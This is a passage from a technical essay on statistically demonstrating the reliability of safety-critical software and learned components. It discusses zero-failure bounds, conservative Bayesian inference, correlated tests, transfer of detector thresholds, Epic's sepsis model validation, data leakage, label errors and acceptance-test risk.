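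Separate teams could also write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once per second. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 90 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The failures of the two pedestrian detectors in fog were not independent either.

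Moderate amounts of testing can wrongly suggest that two versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a parallel argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call these the two "canonical" papers on the subject. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference, which starts with an assessor's beliefs about the failure probability, called the prior, and updates them with the test results. Suppose the assessor initially considers every failure probability from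 0 to 1 equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m tests will also succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If all failure probabilities are treated as equally likely before testing, a system that has handled n demands without failure has a one-half chance of handling the next n + 1 without failure. A long record without failures therefore gives only about an even chance of another record of the same length. Even after 4,602 successful demands, the nuclear software would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000. A feasible test can make someone confident of a billion hours without failure only if they were nearly convinced before the test began.

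Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. In their example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They consider this exception of little use for aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs per second.

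Image classifiers partly fit the exception, because a computer can process stored photographs much faster than a conveyor belt or a car supplies new ones. But the system with one input a day would still need over 400 million independent test cases, which people would have to collect and label with fewer mistakes than the component makes. Many claims about learned components are far less ambitious. Showing that a camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 defects is laborious but feasible.

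### Operating history under IEC 61508

Software that has been in service for years may already have run for the necessary hours. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and Annex D of Part 7 gives guidelines for judging existing software from operating experience, using the mathematics of independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood work out what this mathematics implies for each SIL.

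| Level | Highest failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed (95% / 99% confidence) | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% / 99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 / 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million / 46 million |
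| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million / 460 million |

The dispute is about when anyone may use such numbers. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a safety integrity level (SIL). They describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than twice what SIL 3 requires at 99% confidence. They reject this kind of claim and criticise the annex for giving sparse and sometimes misleading information about the conditions it must meet. The software must carry nothing over from one run to the next, every failure must be recorded, and the inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as in the old one. These conditions are hard to meet for an operating system, because one run lasts from start-up to shut-down and the same sequence of inputs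 hardly ever occurs twice.

Two examples show how small differences between the old use and the new one can matter. In some programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode, which disables the safety function. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally does in the new one, the operating history will contain no sign of the problem. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

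However, requiring exactly the same distribution seems too strict for modest claims. If 1 in 10,000 future inputs are of a new kind, they can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. An increase that large would use up the whole limit for SIL 4 but barely affect a claim of 1 in 10.

A static model that labels each photograph separately easily meets the condition about earlier runs, because previous photographs don't affect its output. Recording every failure is much harder. When the tablet camera accepts a cracked tablet, nobody notices unless a patient or a laboratory finds the crack. The camera could therefore run for a million hours without a complaint and still have missed cracked tablets.

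### Giving credit for earlier evidence

In 2016, a RAND Corporation study applied the zero-failure bound to the American rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This looked out of reach at the time. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, recall that Google had cited 1.4 million miles of road tests in hearings before Congress. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more than that, and researchers can now compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

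Zhao and colleagues object that the bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the road test. For example, a car may have a simple conventional backup that stops it safely, which engineers can verify by the usual methods. Bayesian inference can include such evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when failures are rare, the details of the prior can determine the result.

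Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". Many full priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claimed failure rate after the test.

Let p be the human rate, ε a hundredth of it, and θ the assessor's initial confidence that the car's rate is at most ε. If there are no fatalities, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst that the assessor's statement allows for a good car. It puts the rest just above p, because a car that barely fails the requirement is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. After n miles without a fatality, Bayes' theorem gives

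confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and p − ε is about 1.08 per 100 million miles, so the car needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million. The two methods require about the same distance when θ is close to one half.

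The method requires fewer miles, but the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding evidence for such strong initial confidence in a self-driving car is an unsolved problem. The method is more useful for modest claims. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 needs 830 tests without a failure, instead of 2,995, to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

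### Why one failure can rule out a claim

A single failure changes which prior is least favourable. After one fatality, showing a rate below 4.12 fatalities per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles in total with a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion with conservative inference and θ = 0.9.

This is because the method now assumes a good car would be extremely safe. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one fatality per quadrillion (10¹⁵) miles, since even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on this rate. A car that safe would almost never have had a fatality, so the one that happened is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. It takes billions of further miles to outweigh that evidence.

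If the assessor had set the lowest possible rate at zero, the prior could have put the 90% on a perfect car. The fatality would then have reduced the probability of a good car to exactly zero. No further driving could have raised it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that this is a general problem for assessors who state very little. Suppose an assessor states only how likely it is that the failure probability lies below some value. After one failure, the method rules out a perfect system and assumes that the alternative fails almost every time. The guaranteed probability of future success is then zero, however many successes follow. To avoid this, the assessor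 has to divide the range into at least three bands and give some probability to a middle band of very reliable but imperfect systems.

Even then, the middle band must be low enough. In one example, the aim is a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the middle band runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and each band has the same probability as under a uniform prior, the system needs 46,861 demands with no failures or 52,320 with one. Under the uniform prior itself, it needs 4,602 or 9,229. But if the top of the middle band is above about 1 in 4,600, a single failure makes the aim unachievable. Even unlimited success would then guarantee only that the failure probability is no higher than the top of the band, and a system that fails this often has more than a 1% chance of failing within 46 demands.

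Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the method can only use what the assessor was willing to state. That seems right, but it also means that two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system from the same test results. Assessors therefore have to fix their statements before the test, because adding a convenient middle band after seeing a failure would be fitting the prior to the test results.

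### Doubts about independence

Nearly all of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. But failures often cluster, either because inputs change gradually, so an input that the software gets wrong may be followed by similar ones that it also gets wrong, or because one failure corrupts the program's memory. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

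The model has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, so a run of successes has probability 1 − x however long it is. The assessor states how likely it is that the tests are positively correlated, and the method again uses the least favourable prior.

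When test results may be correlated, more successes can make an assessor less confident in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system meets this limit first rises and then falls. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands would have only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests in a row, whereas one that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands, but with perfectly correlated results, would have a 99.99% chance. Such a clean record therefore suggests that something is wrong with the test. The inputs may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may have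 missed failures.

A few failures during the test can therefore help, because they show that the results are not all bound to be the same. Confidence also falls less if the system might be perfect, but it may still have an upper limit. If the assessor sees a 70% chance that the system is perfect and a 10% chance that its results are positively correlated, no number of successes can guarantee more than 87.5% confidence. Salako and Zhao do not consider perfection a realistic hope for self-driving cars.

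Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and engineers can look for evidence against it by putting a deliberately damaged model through the same test. If that model also passes, the test is too easy or the checking program is broken. Engineers can also reduce correlation by spreading the tests over many separate recordings instead of using many frames from a few.

### Simulation and deliberate sampling of rare failures

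Most inputs in a random test are easy, so engineers can run fewer tests by concentrating on the hard ones. Suppose a car's rate of failing to brake for pedestrians must be below 1 in 10,000. A random test needs 29,956 encounters without a failure. If the car can fail only in fog, and fog accounts for 1% of encounters, the limit is equivalent to 1 failure in 100 foggy encounters. Engineers then need only 299 tests without a failure, all in fog.

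The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If fog accounts for 3% of encounters, the same 299 tests support only a limit of 3 in 10,000. If the car can also fail in clear weather, the developers have to test that too. Reserving half of the original limit for clear weather would require about 59,000 successful tests there, nearly twice as many as random testing required.

Importance sampling is a more general version of this idea. Engineers choose each input x with a probability g(x) instead of Pr(x), its share in real use, and correct for the difference by weighting each failure by Pr(x)/g(x). As before, w(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

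failure probability = Σ g(x) × [Pr(x)/g(x)] × w(x)

The g(x) cancel out, so the estimate is right on average as long as g(x) is above zero wherever the component can fail. The estimate also varies much less if the failures are mostly where g(x) is large. But suppose the developers run 10,000 tests, half in fog and half in clear weather. Each failure in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each failure in clear weather has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. One unexpected failure in clear weather therefore counts as much as 99 in fog and raises the estimate by about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

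Simulators allow another method, called splitting. If a simulated car collides in one run out of a million, estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs. Engineers can instead divide the approach to a collision into six stages, such as successively shorter distances to the obstacle, so that about one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. They save the runs that reach a stage and start many new ones from there. In the ideal case, 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in total, give the same precision. Splitting requires a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance works for a collision, but there may be no comparable measure for a camera that is about to miss a crack.

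All of these methods estimate the failure probability in the simulator, which may lack the glare or dirt that causes failures on real roads. If the component would fail on 1 in 10,000 real inputs that it handles correctly in simulation, a simulated failure probability of one in a million is far below the real one. The developers can check for such mismatches by running the component on matched real and simulated cases, but the zero-failure bound applies to this check too. To show at 95% confidence that mismatches affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, they need about 30,000 real cases without a mismatch.

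## Whether a test result holds in the conditions of use

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to real roads only as far as the simulated inputs resemble real ones. Tests on real recordings have the same limitation, because an indicator measures a model on particular inputs, and changing either can change the result. Dong and colleagues therefore treat reliability as dependent on how people use the software.

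### One score for a mixture of conditions

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria, give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. Of the parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. Engineers test the system on a random sample of production and find that 80% of its answers are right. It could achieve this by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, because

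overall accuracy = Σ share of condition × accuracy in that condition

and 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% is 80%. If a large order raises the share of red parts to a half, the accuracy falls to 50%, although nobody has touched the model.

The engineers could instead test equal numbers of red and blue parts. If the system then scored 80%, it would have judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the blue ones. But the 80% would no longer estimate the share of right answers in production, where a system that gets all the blue parts and 60% of the red parts right would be right 92% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how the engineers chose the parts to interpret the score.

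Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids this problem. As Patel and Jung point out, a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so a component that meets a limit on errors in every condition also meets it for any mixture of them. This holds only if the inputs within each condition resemble those in the test. It also requires many tests, since by the zero-failure bound, showing an error rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 successful tests in each condition.

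### What makes test data representative

The EU's AI Act has a provision on representative data, but in their white paper Schweighofer and colleagues note that there is no exact definition yet of what this means for machine learning. They propose a written definition that describes how the inputs arise in practice, the technical requirements for recording them, such as lighting and camera resolution, and a sampling plan that an outsider could repeat. Test data are representative if engineers draw them independently and at random according to this definition. Because people may read the text differently, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and interpret the text as an average informed user would.

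This definition makes representativeness depend on how the engineers collected the data. That seems right, because nobody can look through 10,000 photographs and confirm that they match future use in every respect that affects a neural network's output. However, a random sample requires access to everything the component will encounter, which a factory has for this month's tablets but a car maker doesn't have for next winter's roads. Where random sampling is impossible, developers have to divide the intended use into conditions, collect data in each, and estimate how common each will be.

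### Estimating performance in each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method for this. They trained an object detector on a public collection of driving images and tested it on about 10,000 others, which they sorted by weather and time of day. The table shows how many of the people in the test images the detector found.

| Situation | People | Found | Recall | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
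|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detector missed most of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, but there were so few of them in the test that leaving them out would raise overall recall by only 0.04 percentage points. If a tenth of the people a car encountered were in those conditions, overall recall would fall to about 61%.

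CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts in each situation. For fog, this gives (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. The uncertainty is the imaginary share of the total, here 2/24, or 0.08. The method avoids extreme conclusions from very little data. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The measured recall is 0%, but the CUBICS estimate is 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67.

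To obtain an overall figure, CUBICS weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs. In this experiment the frequencies came from the test images, so the overall recall for people was the same as before, 65.3%, though with 21 times the uncertainty. The weighting changes the overall figure only when developers replace these frequencies with ones from actual use. CUBICS can also allow for uncertainty about which situation applies. If a car's system gives an 80% probability of rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

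Herd and colleagues place fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. This is too generous, because the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 5 out of 22 people runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall recall. But the interval assumes that the 22 people are independent, and they may have appeared together in a few images.

The number of situations also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features of the surroundings with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and 299 successful tests in each would total nearly 18 million. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that many situations would contain hardly any data and suggest grouping them. But a weakness can go unnoticed in a group's result just as it can in an overall score, for example if the detector fails on people in dark clothing at night. The method also cannot account for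 a situation that nobody thought to define.

### Rejecting uncertain outputs

A component can also avoid errors by withholding its least certain outputs. Choosing a strict enough threshold is difficult. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution.

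Suppose the developers of a car detector want at most 1% of the detections it accepts to be wrong, on average over all scans, and have 1,000 independent scans. They list some thresholds in advance and calculate a p-value for each, from the strictest to the most lenient. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance of a result this good if the true share of wrong detections were above 1%. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.05. With the test that Patel and Jung use, a measured share of 0.3% gives a p-value of about 0.03 and passes, while 0.4% gives about 0.08 and fails. The developers stop at the first failure and choose the last threshold that passed.

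The chosen threshold meets the 1% limit with a probability of at least 95%. Because the developers test the thresholds in a fixed order, they can choose one that breaks the limit only if they wrongly pass the first threshold on the list that is too lenient. The chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. But the guarantee covers only inputs distributed like those 1,000 scans, so if the scans were taken in dry weather, it does not cover rain.

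### A car detector at other distances, in rain and on other data

Patel and Jung (October 2026) tested such a threshold in another condition. Their detector contains four neural networks, trained from different random starting points, and reports a car only if at least three of them find it. They used two measures of its uncertainty. One rises as the boxes that the networks draw around the car overlap less, and the other rises as the networks' confidence falls.

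Patel and Jung used KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. In both, they chose thresholds for nearby cars and applied them to distant ones, and vice versa. In nuScenes, they did the same with clear weather and rain. They also exchanged thresholds between the two collections, each with its own detector. Because the sensor, place and detector all differed, this exchange was a comparison, not a test of any single condition.

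For each transfer, they calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. The target was met if the whole interval was within the limit and exceeded if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise the result was undetermined. Before computing any results, they recorded an error probability of 5%, target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and predictions of the outcomes. They also fixed looser limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaved, but did not count these as safety targets.

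The data contained too few scans to choose any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%. That left eight transfers, two uncertainty measures, three limits and five random divisions of the data, which gave 240 outcomes. When Patel and Jung counted every scan as independent, 168 were decisive, meaning the target was either met or exceeded.

With the limit at 1%, moving the threshold based on box overlap from nuScenes to KITTI was the only transfer that exceeded the limit in all five divisions. Two transfers between distances exceeded it in some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain exceeded it in any. With the limit at 10%, moving a threshold from near to far or from clear weather to rain exceeded the limit in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure. Moving a threshold in the opposite direction always met the limit.

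The thresholds that still met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the software that steers the car would never have received most of the cars that the detector had found. This is largely because the uncertainty measures separate right from wrong detections too poorly for a 1% limit. The transfer was not the main reason, since even thresholds chosen in the new condition itself kept at most 33% in the median division. The detector had also missed many cars before any threshold was applied. It found 86% of the labelled cars in KITTI but only 40% of those in nuScenes, where Patel and Jung had stopped training after about half the usual time.

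### Scans or whole recordings

Consecutive labelled scans in nuScenes are half a second apart and show nearly the same cars from nearly the same position. The independent unit, meaning the piece of data that counts as one separate draw, is therefore closer to a whole recording than to a single scan. When Patel and Jung counted recordings as the independent units, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive. All five were on nuScenes, and in each the detector met the loose 10% limit.

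If each recording counts as one independent unit, neither the nuScenes nor the KITTI validation data could show that the detector met any of the target limits. Showing that it meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 independent units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more units because it uses a stricter error probability of 2.5% for each side of the confidence interval. The nuScenes data contain 6,019 scans but only 150 recordings, of which 24 are in daytime rain, and the KITTI data contain 45 recordings.

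This doesn't mean that thresholds transfer safely. The detector may exceed a target even when the outcome is undetermined. The study also hasn't proved that rain or distance makes thresholds fail, because all its failures came from counting scans rather than recordings. Patel and Jung added the count by recordings after fixing their plan, but it is sounder than the count by scans, as they say themselves.

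The truth probably lies between the two counts. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent units as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of scans, m the number in each recording, and ρ the correlation between scans from the same recording. With about 40 scans per recording, the 6,019 scans are worth about 1,200 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and about 290 if it is 0.5. Patel and Jung plan to estimate this dependence in later work. The effective number could even be below 150, because some nuScenes recordings are pieces of one longer drive on the same day.

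### Why the usual summary score did not fall in rain

Researchers often summarise an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows how the AUROC changed in four transfers that exceeded a limit, when Patel and Jung counted scans.

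| Transfer | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each scan rose from 9% to 17%. The AUROC depends only on how well the measure ranks detections, not on how many are wrong. For example, if a threshold always accepts half of the correct detections and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 9% of accepted detections will be wrong when 33% of all detections are wrong, and about 13% when 42% are. The second figure exceeds a 10% limit, although the ranking is equally good in both cases. In the study, the wrong detections were also spread differently over the scans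 in rain, which added to the rise in the average.

Uncertainty values were lower overall on KITTI than on nuScenes. The median for correct detections was 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the measure distinguished correct from wrong detections better on KITTI. A new threshold can correct a shift like this. If the measure distinguishes them less well, though, a new threshold can't make up for that without discarding more correct detections.

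The rainy recordings also differed from the others in location and traffic, so the rain may not have caused the change. The results come from one type of detector and one class of object, and the AUROC values have no confidence intervals. These weaknesses do not affect the mathematical point that a stable AUROC cannot show that a threshold still meets its limit.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's hospitals

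Hospitals have had the same difficulties with models already in use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and reported an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the included studies, the AUROC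 ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

The change of hospital explains only part of the fall. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The two figures therefore partly measure different tasks. The Michigan task is closer to the intended use, because an alert helps little once a doctor has begun treatment.

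In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and was higher than the first version's at every site. An external test can therefore support a developer's results, but all four health systems had retrained the model first, so the study provides no evidence about the model as delivered.

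Thresholds varied much more between hospitals than the AUROC did. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. At each site's own threshold, only between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. The choice of independent unit also affects the result. Michigan's AUROC was 0.82 when each hospital visit counted once, but 0.75 when every score counted separately and was judged on whether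 it predicted sepsis within the next four hours.

Equipment can have a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, an AI system read breast X-rays from machines made by Siemens, GE and Philips. On the Siemens and GE images, the AI found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 screenings with a separate threshold for each make and 4.91 with a common threshold, while the usual reading by two doctors found 4.85. When the Philips images were included, the AI found 4.90, even with separate thresholds, and the doctors found 5.07. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so these totals alone don't establish that the AI was worse than the doctors.

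A model may even perform well because it detects which equipment was used. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network had apparently learned which scanners and procedures hospitals used for patients with likely fractures. Randomly splitting the images into training and test data cannot reveal this, because both sets contain the same pattern.

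However, a model can score lower elsewhere without having learned the wrong thing, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

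### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data influences the training. In nuScenes, it occurs because the standard training and test recordings include many of the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined models that draw a map of the road from a car's sensors. The models seemed to recognise places from training and reproduce the maps they had learned, and they did much worse when the training and test streets were different.

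*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measured how SparseDrive, a model that maps the road and plans the car's path, performs when its training and test data come from separate places. Its mapping score fell by 59% and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. At a drop-off zone in Singapore, the model trained on the standard data predicted the layout before the zone came into view, while the model trained on other streets predicted a straight road.

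*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) compared scenes within the standard test data and found that overlap with the training streets substantially influenced the score. For a small map area, the model scored 54.0 out of 100 on scenes outside the training streets, close to the 54.7 it scored when developers separated all the training and test streets. This suggests that the lower score on the new test streets was not simply due to those streets being harder.

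Whether a test is flawed for using the same streets as the training data depends on the system's intended use. A shuttle bus that will only drive one route can legitimately rely on memorized details of that route, and its developers should test it there on later days. A car sold for use anywhere needs a test in places that are not in its training data.

Patel and Jung's results contain a milder example. They chose and tested a threshold in the same nuScenes condition, using separate parts of the data. The threshold exceeded its limit in none of 112 outcomes when they assigned scans to the two parts at random, and in 5 of 113 when they kept each recording in one part. Both results are within the 7.5% that their method allows, but the random split may have made the first result look better than it should have by putting neighbouring scans in both parts.

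### Repeated use of one test set

Test data can also lose their value when a team uses them to choose between models, even if none of the data enter the training set. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the tablet camera, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 100 defective tablets. Each version has a 5.8% chance of missing 5 or fewer. If the versions err independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one will do so. The team might choose that version and report a miss rate of 5% or less. Similar models often make similar mistakes, which makes such a low result less likely, but choosing the version with the fewest misses still tends to make the reported rate too low.

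Schweighofer and colleagues describe the same problem for a single model that has to meet several requirements. If a model meets none of 20 requirements and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the error probability by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each would have an error probability of 0.25%, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take 597 successes with no failures, instead of 299.

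This correction works only if the team counts every attempt, including abandoned versions. It is also insufficient if developers look at the failures and adjust the model to fix them, because the next version then depends on the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues would therefore keep the development team from inspecting the test data. A team that has already seen the test data needs new data for the final test.

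### Wrong labels

Every error rate depends on labels that people assign, and experts often disagree about them. Van Calster and colleagues report a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52. For another 11, the vote was four to three, so replacing one radiologist could have changed the majority label and caused a model's correct answer to be counted as an error.

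Labels in driving data also contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes in KITTI. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports a search mainly for pedestrians missing from the original KITTI labels, which also found 85 labels that marked a pedestrian where there was none. Experts who checked 200 random images after correction found two in which a pedestrian was arguably still unlabelled.

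A missing label makes a correct detection count as a false alarm. In one of Patel and Jung's KITTI tests, 1,536 of the accepted detections that counted as wrong were within the camera image and matched no labelled object. Some may have been real cars that nobody had labelled, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many. They had excluded 2,454 detections that lay on vans or in unlabelled regions. Including these changed none of the outcomes on which all five divisions of the data had agreed.

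The rarer the component's errors, the more wrong labels distort its measured error rate. Suppose the tablet camera misses 1 in 1,000 defective tablets, but 1 in 200 of the test tablets labelled "defective" is good. The camera correctly accepts nearly all of these good tablets, but each acceptance is counted as a miss. Its measured miss rate is then about 0.6%, six times the true rate.

The factory can find such mistakes by re-examining every tablet on which the camera and the label disagree. But this finds only the label errors that count against the camera. Inspectors also need to recheck a random sample of the tablets on which the two agree, because the camera may have learned the technician's mistakes.

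## Deciding whether measured performance is good enough

Rechecking the labels makes the tablet camera's measured miss rate more trustworthy, but the factory still has to decide whether to install the camera. Because the factory never learns the true miss rate, it could accept a camera that misses too many defective tablets or reject one that is good enough. The acceptance criterion and the size of the test determine how likely each mistake is.

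### Accepting a bad camera or rejecting a good one

Suppose the factory considers a true miss rate of 2% unacceptable and 0.5% good. It shows the camera 300 new defective tablets and accepts it if it misses at most 2. For a camera with a true miss rate of p, the binomial formula gives

chance of passing = (1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850 × p² × (1 − p)²⁹⁸

The three terms are the chances of no misses, one miss and two misses. For p = 0.02 they add up to 0.060, so the bad camera passes about 6% of the time. For p = 0.005 they add up to 0.809, so the good camera passes about 81% of the time and is rejected about 19% of the time.

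The first mistake harms patients. The second mostly harms the manufacturer, though patients may also suffer if the factory keeps using a worse inspection method. The table shows how other rules divide the risk.

| Defective tablets tested | Misses allowed | Chance that the bad camera passes | Chance that the good camera fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.7% | 44% |
| 300 | 2 | 6.0% | 19% |
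| 300 | 3 | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 600 | 6 | 4.4% | 3.3% |

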